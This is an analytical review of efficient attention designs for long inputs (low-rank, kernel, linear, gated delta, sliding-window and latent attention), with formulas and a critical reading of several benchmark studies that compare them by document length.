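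Full attention computes an $n \times n$ table of weights, with one row for each of the $n$ tokens. The table's rank is the smallest number of row patterns whose weighted sums can produce every row. The rank is 1 if every token spreads its attention in the same way, and $n$ if every token attends only to itself, because then no row can be built from the others. A table of rank $k$ can be written as the product of an $n \times k$ table and a $k \times n$ table. For 4,096 tokens and a rank of 256, these two tables hold 2.1 million numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full table.

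Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, analyzed the attention tables of RoBERTa on 512-token inputs and found that a fairly small number of patterns accounted for most of each table, especially in the upper layers. Their model therefore never computes the full table. It uses two learned matrices, $E$ and $F$, to squeeze the keys and values of $n$ positions into $k$ slots:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(EK)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) FV$$

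With $k = 128$, each slot represents an average of 4 tokens in a 512-token input and 256 tokens in a 32,768-token input. Suppose each slot averages neighboring tokens, and the one token containing the evidence scores 8 while all others score 0. At 512 tokens, the evidence's slot scores 2 and gets 5.5% of the attention weight. The evidence makes up a quarter of that slot's value, so it contributes about 1.4% of the output. At 32,768 tokens, it contributes 0.003%. With full attention, it would contribute 85% at 512 tokens and 8% at 32,768.

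A learned $E$ can do better than plain averaging by favoring certain positions, such as the beginning. But it is the same for every text, so it can't give more weight to the one clause that matters in a particular contract.

In the Linformer paper, 128 slots were enough to predict hidden words almost as well as full attention at 512 tokens. With 256 slots, perplexity stayed about the same as the input grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens. But Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each length, and nearby words are often enough to guess a hidden one. On four classification tasks, a 128-slot model averaged 91.75%, compared with 92.25% for RoBERTa. Three tasks use sentences or short passages and the fourth uses film reviews, so none tests whether the model can find a detail in a long document.

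The theory doesn't help much at these lengths either. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a review, calls the theory's assumptions very restrictive. One of the proofs uses $k = 5\ln n/(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3)$ slots for $n$ tokens and a relative error of $\varepsilon$. For a 10% error at 4,096 tokens, that is about 4,600 slots, more than the number of tokens.

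$E$ and $F$ also limit the model to a maximum input length, because they have one column per position. A model trained on 512 tokens has no column for token 513. Left-to-right generation is also difficult because each slot mixes tokens from the whole input. A token that attends to a slot therefore receives information from the later tokens it is supposed to predict. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) notes that this mixing makes later tokens hard to hide. To hide them, the model would need a separate set of slots for every prefix of the text.

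*Nyströmformer*, by Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), avoids the learned matrices. It averages segments of the input into $m$ landmark queries $\tilde Q$ and landmark keys $\tilde K$, and rebuilds the table from three smaller ones:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\tilde K^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde Q\tilde K^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)^{+} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\tilde QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

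The first factor compares every query with the landmark keys, and the last compares the landmark queries with every key. The middle factor is a generalized inverse, marked by the plus sign, that corrects for overlap between landmarks. The method doesn't require a fixed input length $n$, but each landmark still averages over more tokens as the input grows and includes later tokens.

### Performer estimates softmax with random features

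Kernel attention keeps every position but changes how the model scores a match between a query and a key. Softmax attention uses $\exp(q \cdot k)$, which the model must compute separately for each query-key pair. Kernel attention replaces this with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, so the model can add up the transformed keys and values once and reuse the sum for every query.

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, found a $\phi$ that gives the softmax scores correctly on average. With $q$ and $k$ scaled so that $q \cdot k$ is the attention score, and $\omega$ a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution,

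$$\exp(q \cdot k) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\exp\left(\omega \cdot q - \tfrac{\|q\|^2}{2}\right)\exp\left(\omega \cdot k - \tfrac{\|k\|^2}{2}\right)\right]$$

Performer draws $m$ such vectors and averages over them. Every term in the average is positive, whereas earlier attempts used sines and cosines, which can produce negative weights and made training unstable.

The error is largest where it matters most. From the paper's formula, the mean squared error relative to the true value is

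$$\frac{\exp(\|q+k\|^2) - 1}{m}$$

For a pair with a positive score $s$, $\|q+k\|^2$ is at least $4s$. With 256 random vectors and a score of 2, the typical error is therefore at least 3.4 times the true value. At a score of 8, which gave the evidence 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, reducing the typical error to the size of the true value would take about 80 trillion random vectors. With far fewer, the estimate is usually much too low, so it misses a sharp peak of attention.

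Choromanski and colleagues prove, for one version of the method, that the number of random vectors needed doesn't depend on input length, as long as the queries and keys are limited in size. But for a token to keep the same softmax weight as the input grows, its score's lead over the other tokens' scores must increase by 0.69 with each doubling of the input. If the other scores stay near zero, each doubling multiplies the number of vectors needed by 16.

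A model trained this way from the start can learn scores that are easier to estimate. A Performer given an ordinary transformer's weights began with an accuracy of only 0.07, partly because small errors grow from layer to layer, but it recovered quickly with further training. On protein sequences, the most accurate version used a simple $\phi$ that doesn't approximate softmax.

### Linear attention keeps a running state

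Once $\phi$ no longer has to imitate softmax, attention becomes very simple. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) used a function that just makes every entry positive, and computed attention as a state that each token updates:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}$$

This is linear attention, and Infini-attention reads its memory in the same way. Later tokens can't affect a token's output, the input has no maximum length, and every token takes the same amount of computation. The drawback is that $S$ stays the same size as the text grows.

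Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, worked out what this means for recall. Leave out $\phi$ and $z$, and suppose that every key has length 1. If the model looks up the first key, it gets

$$S k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} (k_j \cdot k_1)\, v_j$$

The first term is the right answer, and the remaining terms are interference. The interference is guaranteed to vanish only if all the other keys are orthogonal to $k_1$. A $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors, so a head with 128-dimensional keys can hold at most 128 associations without interference.

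Interference between associations in the state grows with the input. Two random 128-dimensional keys of length 1 have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.09. With 32 other associations in the state, the interference is about half as large as the value the model is retrieving. With 128 it is equally large, and with 8,192 it is eight times as large.

### Recall against state size

The limit of $d$ is stricter than most tasks require, because the model only needs to tell the right answer from the other words in its vocabulary, not recover the exact value. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified version of Mamba, a recurrent model whose core is close to linear attention. They found that recalling facts with high probability requires a state that grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary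 size, and that a state of that order is enough. Ten times as many facts therefore need a state ten times as large, or a hundred times as large in their construction for guaranteed recall in any context.

Measurements fit the milder rule. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to store random key-value pairs and return the value for each key. A model with a state of $S$ numbers could recall about $S/32$ pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and $S/36$ with 32,768. The number of parameters and the arrangement of heads mattered much less. Accuracy fell smoothly as pairs were added.

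That rule predicts about 3,600 pairs for one layer of the researchers' 340-million-parameter language models. They then trained single layers with the same state size on 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token input. Plain linear attention returned 3,018 of the pairs, and DeltaNet, a version that can overwrite old values, returned 3,442.

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same tendency on a smaller scale. More pairs required a larger state, while full attention was right at least 99.9% of the time throughout. However, full attention needs storage that grows with every token.

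### Forgetting and overwriting

Since the state can't hold everything, newer designs manage it more carefully. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined two earlier ideas into the gated delta rule:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The model computes both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, from the current token. The factor $\alpha_t$ controls forgetting: a value near 0 clears the whole state, for example when the text changes subject. The factor $\beta_t$ controls overwriting. For a key of length 1, looking up $k_t$ after the update gives

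$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

With $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. ARMT's matrix memory overwrites values in the same way, whereas plain linear attention returns a blend of the old and new values.

Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 4,000-token inputs and tested them on three needle tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers:

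| Model | Number in repeated text, 4,000 tokens | Same, 8,000 | Number in essays, 4,000 | Random identifier in essays, 1,000 | Same, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (overwriting) | 99.0 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 85.2 | 22.4 |
| Mamba2 (forgetting) | 65.4 | 30.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.4 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 86.6 | 27.6 |

Repeated text contains almost nothing worth storing, so the task mostly measures how long the model retains the needle. Forgetting hurts here because even if $\alpha_t$ is 0.999 at every token, less than 2% of an association remains after 4,096 tokens. Essays fill the state with other content, so a model that can't forget does badly on them. Overwriting seems to help most with the identifiers, which are long and random.

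Even with this combination, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy at finding numbers in essays fell from 92.2% at 4,000 tokens to 29.6% at 8,000, twice its training length. *Triadic Linear Attention*, a 2026 paper that proposes a larger, three-dimensional state, notes that forgetting and overwriting help a model use its state better but don't increase the state's capacity.

Forgetting can also waste some of the state's capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention got 91.4% right, while Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay factor for each entry of the key, got 48.5%. Many of those factors never came close enough to 1 to preserve the tokens.

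### Ordinary training leaves much of the state unused

A language model may not store thousands of associations even if its state has room for them. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models a passage followed by a copy of it, and measured how often the models correctly predicted each token of the copy from the correct tokens before it. In a 2,048-token copy, DeltaNet predicted 56% of the tokens correctly and full attention 95.4%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was roughly 50%, about the same as if it hadn't seen the original.

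After training on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens with its state size unchanged. Its accuracy declined gradually beyond that length, to 62% at 16,384 tokens, whereas full attention with rotary position encoding fell from 100% at 4,096 to 3% at 8,192. But the training lowered DeltaNet's accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Ordinary text may give models too little practice at recalling earlier text. In the researchers' sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same context. The researchers therefore repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Used throughout training, these changes raised Kimi Delta Attention's average on needle tests of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens from 37.2% to 54.4%, which still left almost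 half of the needles unfound. They also made the model's general predictions slightly worse.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, reached a similar conclusion with tiny models. Some models that could recall 32 pairs did no better than chance when they had to recall one of only 4 pairs after a stretch of distracting tokens, so capacity can't have been the problem. When training started with short distances and gradually lengthened them, the same design's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100%, although only 7 of 10 training runs succeeded.

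They also found that adding a short convolution outside the state improves recall. Linear attention takes the key and the value it stores from the same token, but in a text such as "code 4821" the name and the number are different tokens. The convolution mixes each token with the few before it, so the name and the number can be stored as a pair. With the state size held constant, adding a convolution to a gated delta model raised recall of 32 pairs from 52% to 98%. Much of that gap closed when the researchers tuned the learning rate of each version separately, so part of the convolution's benefit is that it makes recall easier to learn.

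### A sliding window against converted models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so several groups have converted existing transformers to linear attention with some further training. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) compared these converted models with a change that needs no training, which is to keep the original model and let each token attend only to the first four tokens and a window of recent ones.

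On short tests of knowledge and reasoning, a window of only 64 tokens kept 99.0% of the original models' average score, about the same as the best conversion method. On longer inputs, the window did clearly better. These are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 256 tokens. LoLCATs is a conversion method that combines linear attention with a window of the same size:

| Method | Number in repeated text, 4,000 tokens | Number in essays, 4,000 | Random identifier in essays, 4,000 | BABILong, 1,000 | BABILong, 4,000 |
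|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window with attention sinks | 14.6 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 20 | 15 |
| LoLCATs | 2.2 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 22 | 3 |
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 70 | 60 |

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues say the window alone scores 2 to 10 times higher than LoLCATs on needle tests and BABILong, which fits most of the 4,000-token results. Since LoLCATs already includes a window, its linear part evidently added little here and may have interfered. The window alone still scores poorly. It covers only about 6% of a 4,000-token input, while full attention finds nearly every needle.

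The window scored lower in some comparisons. LoLCATs was slightly ahead of it on BABILong at 1,000 tokens. On a broader version of that test, a converted model called QRWKV7 scored 48.4% at 8,000 tokens and 45.2% at 16,000, while a 512-token window on the same base model scored 43.6% and 44.2%.

These results don't settle the case for models trained with linear attention from the start. LoLCATs had 40 million tokens of further training to turn keys and values made for softmax into ones that can share a fixed state. Gated DeltaNet, a much smaller model than Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 100 billion tokens and scored 91.4%, 92.2% and 27.6% on the same three needle tasks at 4,000 tokens. The two papers used different training data and set-ups, so their scores aren't a fair comparison of linear attention and windows, but they do show that the low scores of converted models aren't a general limit of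 linear attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also say that linear attention needs training from scratch or extensive conversion, and they didn't include models that keep some full-attention layers.

### Latent attention keeps every position

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also relies on low-rank compression, but it compresses each token separately. It stores a shorter vector for each token, from which every head can compute its own key and value. Linformer instead turns the keys of $n$ tokens into $k$ slots, and linear attention adds all tokens into one state.

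A million-token input therefore still leaves a million entries in storage. MLA can lose some detail about each token, but it doesn't merge neighboring tokens or compress the whole text into a fixed-size state. It also doesn't reduce dilution, because the softmax still spreads attention over all million entries.

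## The three designs compared by document length

Papers that introduce a new attention design usually test it on tasks of their own choosing, so their scores are hard to compare. Qin, Feng and Van Durme tested sliding windows with global tokens, segment recurrence and kernel attention on the same tasks and broke some of the results down by length. They found that global tokens help a lot with long documents if the task includes a question whose tokens can be made global. Their evidence on recurrence is weaker, and they left kernel attention out of their length charts.

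### Comparing each model with a restricted version of itself

The study, presented at the EACL conference in 2023, covers seven datasets. Two have texts that average less than BERT's limit of 512 tokens, with 399 in DocNLI (deciding whether a document supports a statement) and 467 in OntoNotes (coreference). The average is 2,895 tokens in TriviaQA (finding the answer to a question in a document), 3,700 in Qasper (questions about research papers) and 4,200 in QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long passages). The longest texts, which the models had to summarize, are TV transcripts, averaging 5,600 tokens, and government reports, averaging 7,900.

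Qin and colleagues tested Longformer and BigBird, which use windows with global tokens; XLNet, which uses recurrence; and Performer, which uses kernel attention. They used LED, a version of Longformer that generates text, for summaries and questions that need a written answer. They didn't test Linformer or any other low-rank model.

These models differ in pretraining as well as attention, so comparing their scores directly would mix the effects of both. The researchers instead compared each model with a restricted version of itself. For Longformer and BigBird, they cut the input into chunks of 128 to 1,536 tokens, ran the model on each chunk separately and joined the outputs. For XLNet, they switched off the memory. Performer had no pretrained version for general language tasks, so they copied the weights of RoBERTa and SpanBERT (another relative of BERT) into it and trained it on each task.

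### A global question helps most in long documents

These are the F1 scores on TriviaQA:

| Model | Chunks of 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | Whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, windows only | 54.26 | 58.83 | 63.88 | 63.91 | 63.66 |
| Longformer, question global | – | – | – | – | 72.96 |
| BigBird | 55.28 | 59.39 | 63.51 | 66.50 | 71.78 |
| RoBERTa | 55.81 | 60.29 | 63.45 | – | – |
| XLNet without memory | 51.46 | 56.26 | 60.05 | – | – |
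| XLNet with memory | 52.71 | 57.96 | 62.85 | – | – |
| Performer with RoBERTa's weights | 23.17 | 21.87 | 21.11 | – | – |

Longformer with windowed attention alone scored no higher on the whole input than on separate 512-token chunks. Giving the question global attention raised its score by 9.3 points. BigBird always makes its first two blocks global, and the researchers put the question there, so global attention on the question could also explain why BigBird scored 8.3 points higher on the whole input than on 512-token chunks.

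The advantage of global tokens grew with document length. All the models did well on short documents, where most tokens are close to the question. In a document of 4,000 tokens, information about the question has to pass through many windows to reach the end, unless the question's tokens are global. The growing advantage is the study's best evidence that an attention design can reduce the loss of accuracy on longer documents.

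The researchers checked the result by resampling the test questions 1,024 times and counting how often one model beat the other. The difference was significant (p < 0.01). This test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

To find out whether global tokens really directed the models towards the question, the researchers measured how sensitive each prediction was to each token:

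$$\alpha_i = \left\| \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_i} \right\|_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error on the right answer and $e_i$ is token $i$'s input vector. A large $\alpha_i$ means that a small change to $e_i$ would change the error a lot. In the models with global tokens, the question accounted for a larger share of the total sensitivity. This doesn't settle whether the question's attention to the text matters more than the text's attention to the question.

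On Qasper, LED scored 18.79 with windowed attention alone and 28.64 when the question also had global attention. BART, an ordinary model that accepts at most 1,024 tokens, scored 26.30, so LED's gain over it was only 2.34 points.

### More selective attention with a worse score

QuALITY is the exception. LED's accuracy fell from 31.21% to 29.87% when the researchers made both the question and the candidate answers global. They suspect that too many global tokens add noise. The drop is small enough that it could be chance, and neither version scored far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

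The QuALITY result is still useful because the researchers also measured the entropy of LED's attention while it wrote its answers. For attention weights $a_j$, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

If a model spreads its attention evenly over $m$ tokens, the entropy is $\ln m$, so an entropy of 4 corresponds to about 55 equally weighted tokens. Lower entropy means more selective attention. Global tokens lowered the entropy on both Qasper and QuALITY, but accuracy rose only on Qasper, so a model can evidently concentrate its attention on the wrong passage.

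Selectivity may also explain a modest gain in summarization. LED's decoder, the part that writes the summary, attends to the whole document with or without chunks, so chunking restricts only the part that reads the document. Without chunks, LED's attention had lower entropy. Its score for word overlap with the human summaries rose from 53.86 with 512-token chunks to 56.60 without them on government reports, and from 32.81 to 33.57 on TV transcripts. The researchers didn't break these scores down by length because text length directly affects them.

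### Longer windows didn't help with distant mentions

The clearest result against long-range attention came from coreference resolution, tested with two standard systems. With Coarse2Fine, Longformer scored 77.36 using 512-token chunks, 76.77 using 1,024-token chunks and 76.32 without chunking. With Start2End, its three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. RoBERTa, limited to 512 tokens, scored 76.83 with Coarse2Fine and 77.78 with Start2End.

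The texts average 467 tokens, so longer attention could affect only a minority of documents. But the researchers also grouped pairs of mentions by the distance between them, and Longformer did better with 512-token chunks than with the whole text at every distance, including 512 tokens or more.

The coreference system can link two mentions that the language model never processed together, because it compares the vectors the model produced for each mention. If two chunks each contain the name of the same company, the vectors for the two names can match even though neither chunk's tokens attended to the other's. Long-range attention should matter more when a pronoun is far from the name it refers to, but such pairs are rare.

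The task had no question whose tokens could be made global, so the researchers made every token global. Longformer then computes full attention, using its separate matrices for global tokens. This change lowered the score slightly at most chunk lengths, and by about four points (77.5 to 73.4) with Start2End and 1,024-token chunks.

With Coarse2Fine, RoBERTa reached 78.1 when the researchers overlapped its chunks and ran a small recurrent network over the output. This takes less compute than using a long-range model, and the score is higher than any they report for Longformer or BigBird with Coarse2Fine. The same change made RoBERTa slightly worse with Start2End.

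### XLNet's memory fades quickly

XLNet's memory held as many tokens as one segment, so longer segments also came with a longer memory. The table gives the change in F1 when the researchers switched the memory on:

| Task | Segments of 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
| DocNLI | +3.0 | +5.6 | +6.1 |
| OntoNotes with Coarse2Fine | +0.2 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| OntoNotes with Start2End | +6.7 | −3.7 | −1.3 |

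Qin and colleagues write that memory helped consistently across all their tasks, but the last row is an exception. XLNet seems to have trained poorly with Start2End. Without memory, it scored 45.9 with 128-token segments and 68.2 with 512-token segments, while RoBERTa scored 72.0 and 77.8. I would put little weight on that row as evidence for or against memory.

Long memory also doesn't account for all of the gain on TriviaQA. XLNet scored 60.05 with a 512-token segment and no memory, and 57.96 with a 256-token segment and 256 tokens of memory. The longer segment therefore helped more than a memory that gave each layer access to the same number of tokens.

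The researchers then measured how far back the memory's influence reached. They computed the sensitivity $\alpha_i$ for every token in 128 DocNLI documents of 1,000 to 1,024 tokens. XLNet normally blocks gradients between segments, so they removed the block for this measurement. With 128-token segments, each document has eight segments, and XLNet makes its prediction in the last one. That segment accounted for 53.4% of the total sensitivity and the first for less than 0.01%, whereas equal influence would give each segment 12.5%. From the last segment to the first, the influence fell by an average of at least 70% per segment.

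XLNet could in principle carry information across all eight segments, so its architecture alone doesn't explain such a steep decline. Qin and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because predicting hidden words in pretraining rarely requires distant text, and because the blocked gradients may prevent the model from learning to use its memory well. The measurement has a weakness, though, because it shows where a model that mostly failed at the task was sensitive to its input. XLNet's F1 score on DocNLI was only 32.94 in this set-up.

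### Performer failed on short inputs too

With RoBERTa's weights, Performer scored 21.11 on TriviaQA, compared with 63.45 for RoBERTa itself. Length isn't the main cause of this gap, because Performer was already 33 points behind with chunks of only 128 tokens. The gap grew to 42 points at 512 tokens because RoBERTa improved with longer chunks and Performer didn't.

Another experiment shows how the errors build up from layer to layer. The researchers took a SpanBERT model they had trained for coreference and replaced its layers with Performer layers, starting from the top and keeping the weights. Performance stayed reasonable with only a few layers replaced, but F1 fell from 78 to about 20 with all 12 replaced.

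The paper concludes that more random features can't repair this, because 64 features did only a little better than 4. That range is too narrow to support the conclusion. According to the error formula for Performer's random features, the estimate for a query and key with a score of 2 is typically off by at least 27 times its true value with 4 features, and by about 7 times with 64. Both estimates are too inaccurate to be useful, so comparing them doesn't show what thousands of features would do.

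The weights also came from a model trained with softmax. In experiments by Choromanski and colleagues, Performer recovered from such a transfer with further pretraining, but here the model was trained only on the final task. The results are good evidence against putting Performer into an existing model without further pretraining, but weak evidence against kernel attention in general.

### Which models the length charts contain

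The study has three charts that break scores down by length or distance, and each contains a different set of models:

| Task | What the buckets measure | Models in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Distance between mentions, up to 512 tokens or more | Longformer with chunks of 128 and 512 and on inputs of up to 4,096; XLNet with memory and 512-token segments |
| DocNLI | Document length, with boundaries up to 1,024 tokens | RoBERTa limited to 128 tokens; Longformer limited to 1,024; XLNet with memory and 256-token segments |
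| TriviaQA | Document length, about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens | Longformer with and without a global question; BigBird on the whole input and with 512-token chunks |

None of the three charts includes Performer. Only the DocNLI chart compares windowed attention and recurrence by document length, and it is the least reliable of the three because DocNLI mixes several datasets with different typical lengths.

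The curves for all three models follow the same trend as documents get longer, although RoBERTa processed at most 128 tokens of any input and Longformer processed up to 1,024. If attention over long text caused the trend, RoBERTa and Longformer should differ. The mix of sources is a more likely cause.

The study's only sound chart of accuracy against document length, the one for TriviaQA, compares versions of a single design, so it can't rank the three designs by how much accuracy they lose as documents grow. It shows that windowed attention loses less accuracy on longer documents when the question has global attention. For kernel attention, the needle tests of later models such as Gated DeltaNet are better evidence on length.

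### Long Range Arena and what better tuning did to it

*Long Range Arena* (2020) was an earlier attempt to compare efficient attention designs on equal terms. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten such designs and an ordinary transformer from scratch on six tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Skipping pretraining reduced the compute needed and kept differences in pretraining from affecting the results. None of the ten designs used segment recurrence.

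The tasks are rather artificial. In ListOps, the model must compute the result of nested operations, such as taking the maximum or median of a list. Two other tasks, judging film reviews and deciding whether one research paper cites another, use real text but split it into single characters to make the input longer. The remaining tasks turn each image into a long row of pixels.

BigBird had the highest average, 55.0%, followed by the ordinary transformer with 54.4% and Longformer with 53.5%. Performer and Linformer both scored 51.4%. Results varied widely by task. Performer scored only 18.0% on ListOps, compared with 36.4% for the transformer and 10% for guessing. But Performer had the best score, 77.1%, on Pathfinder, in which the model must decide whether a dashed line connects two points in an image.

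Pathfinder comes in two sizes, 1,024 pixels and about 16,000, which makes it the closest the benchmark has to a comparison of one task at two lengths. Most models scored around 70% on the small images, but none learned the task on the large ones, so this failure differs from the kind that dilution causes in a trained model. The larger images also have longer paths to follow.

Tay and colleagues used mostly fixed settings for all models and warned that tuning could change the ranking. The ranking did change when Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues (2022) repeated the three text tasks in *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks*, using small two-layer models and training each until it converged. Performer's ListOps score rose from 18.0% to 37.1%, and its score on matching papers from 53.8% to 79.8%. All eight designs they tested averaged between 59.3% and 61.7%. Most of the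 differences in the original ranking therefore seem to have come from training rather than attention.

*Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) still compares its own model with the 2020 figures for the transformer and Longformer.

### Eight designs with equal pretraining

Xiong and colleagues then ran a much more realistic comparison, pretraining a large model from scratch with each of the eight kinds of attention. Every model was trained on the same collection of mostly long documents, with inputs of 4,096 tokens and the same number of training steps, and each design was adjusted to use about the same amount of memory. Pretraining from scratch avoided the main weakness of the study by Qin and colleagues, where Performer had to use another model's weights.

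These are the F1 scores on TriviaQA, together with two reduced versions of the block design:

| Attention | Global question | TriviaQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks without overlap | Yes | 73.2 |
| Overlapping blocks | Yes | 72.9 |
| Long-Short (windows plus low-rank) | Yes | 71.4 |
| Sliding window | Yes | 70.7 |
| Sinkhorn (selection by content) | Yes | 68.5 |
| LSH (selection by content) | Yes | 67.5 |
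| Linformer | No | 65.2 |
| Blocks without overlap | No | 61.0 |
| Nyströmformer | No | 57.3 |
| Performer | No | 31.9 |

Local attention clearly outscored low-rank and kernel attention on this task, but much of its lead comes from making the question tokens global. The low-rank and kernel models had no global tokens, and a block model without global tokens or overlap scored 61.0, below Linformer. That score somewhat understates local attention, because such a model can't pass any information between blocks.

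Performer scored only 31.9, even with its own pretraining. Its lack of global tokens can't explain this, because the other designs without them scored far higher. This version of Performer used a simpler function than the random-feature approximation of softmax. It did much better on a small classification task, judging whether news articles are extremely partisan, where it scored 94.9%. The best result on that task was 96.5%, for blocks without overlap.

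The score of 61.0 is also surprising because, in that model, only tokens in the same block as the question can use the question, yet the model still found many of the answers. Either the answers often appear near the beginning, close to the question, or the model can guess which names in a document tend to be answers. Either explanation would make TriviaQA an easier test of long-range attention than its document lengths suggest.

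With the question kept global, increasing the block size from 64 to 256 tokens raised F1 from 68.9 to 73.2, but going to 512 raised it only to 73.5. Most of the benefit of more local context therefore comes within a few hundred tokens. When training started from RoBERTa's weights instead of from scratch, blocks without overlap matched Longformer (77.9 against 77.8) and processed text about twice as fast in pretraining.

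The study reports no results by document length and drops all text beyond 4,096 tokens. It also leaves out segment recurrence, on the grounds that models such as Transformer-XL don't apply directly to these tasks. It is the better comparison of designs, but it can't replace the TriviaQA chart as evidence about length.

### When the first 512 tokens are enough

One result from the same study suggests that long-range attention often seems to make little difference because the start of a document may be enough to do well on the test. The block model without overlap or global tokens scored 85.4 at finding the right Wikipedia article for a question, slightly above the full version's 85.0. The reduced model can use only the first 256 tokens of each article. If those tokens are enough to find the right article, the test can't be used to compare how well different designs read the rest.

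In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) compared more than 20 models that rank documents by relevance to a search query. As a baseline, they ran each type of model on only the first 512 tokens. On standard collections, no model given more of the document beat its own baseline by more than 5% on average. Longformer scored 3.6% above its baseline, and BigBird scored 7.3% below.

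In MS MARCO, the main collection, about 86% of the relevant passages begin within the first 477 tokens. The researchers therefore built a new collection in which the relevant passage never begins before token 512. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, in which a query scores 1 if the right document comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on. Ranking the documents at random would score 0.052 on the new collection.

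| Method | MS MARCO | New collection, no further training | New collection, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, first 512 tokens | 0.404 | 0.017 | 0.091 |
| Longformer, long input | 0.412 | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| BigBird, long input | 0.397 | 0.126 | 0.401 |
| BERT on chunks, best chunk counts | 0.392 | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| BERT on chunks, small transformer combines them | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.419 |

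Models that were almost equal on MS MARCO perform very differently on the new collection, where truncation necessarily fails. Training on documents whose evidence comes late raises Longformer's score from 0.233 to 0.399 without changing its attention design. Longformer had apparently learned from MS MARCO to attend mostly to the beginning of a document. The training examples can therefore cause a fall in accuracy on late evidence, even when the attention design can reach that evidence.

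Scoring each chunk separately was the more robust method before that training, probably because a passage looks much the same to the model whichever chunk it is in. After training, processing the chunks separately and combining them with a small transformer worked best, and did slightly but significantly better than Longformer. The documents were cut off at 1,431 tokens, however, so the results don't show how the methods compare at 10,000 tokens or more.

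Classification studies disagree on whether reading more text helps. Park and colleagues found that the first 512 tokens are often enough. They also scored the models on only those test documents that exceed 512 tokens, which gives a crude comparison by length:

| Method | Partisan news | EU laws | EU laws, sections reversed | Pairs of book summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first 512 tokens | 88.0 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 52.2 |
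| The same plus random sentences | 83.5 | 67.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Longformer | 93.2 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| BERT on 200-token chunks | 86.5 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 58.2 |

The column for paired book summaries is the most informative. Each document joins two summaries, and the model must identify the genres of both books, so a model that reads only the beginning often misses the second book. Longformer scored almost seven points higher than truncation on these pairs, but adding randomly chosen sentences to the truncated text recovered more than two thirds of the difference.

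Longformer's lead on partisan news amounts to only two or three articles in a test set of 65. Its very low scores on EU laws probably reflect a training problem. Longformer had done badly on most of the datasets with the usual learning rates, so the researchers used a rate at least 100 times higher. I wouldn't treat these low scores as evidence against sliding windows.

*Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) was more favorable, finding that accuracy on hospital records and three other datasets clearly improved when models could process more text. Longformer worked well with windows of about 128 tokens and 16 evenly spaced global tokens. Splitting documents into small overlapping segments also worked well. The two studies are compatible if the useful information is spread through a hospital record but concentrated at the start of an EU law.

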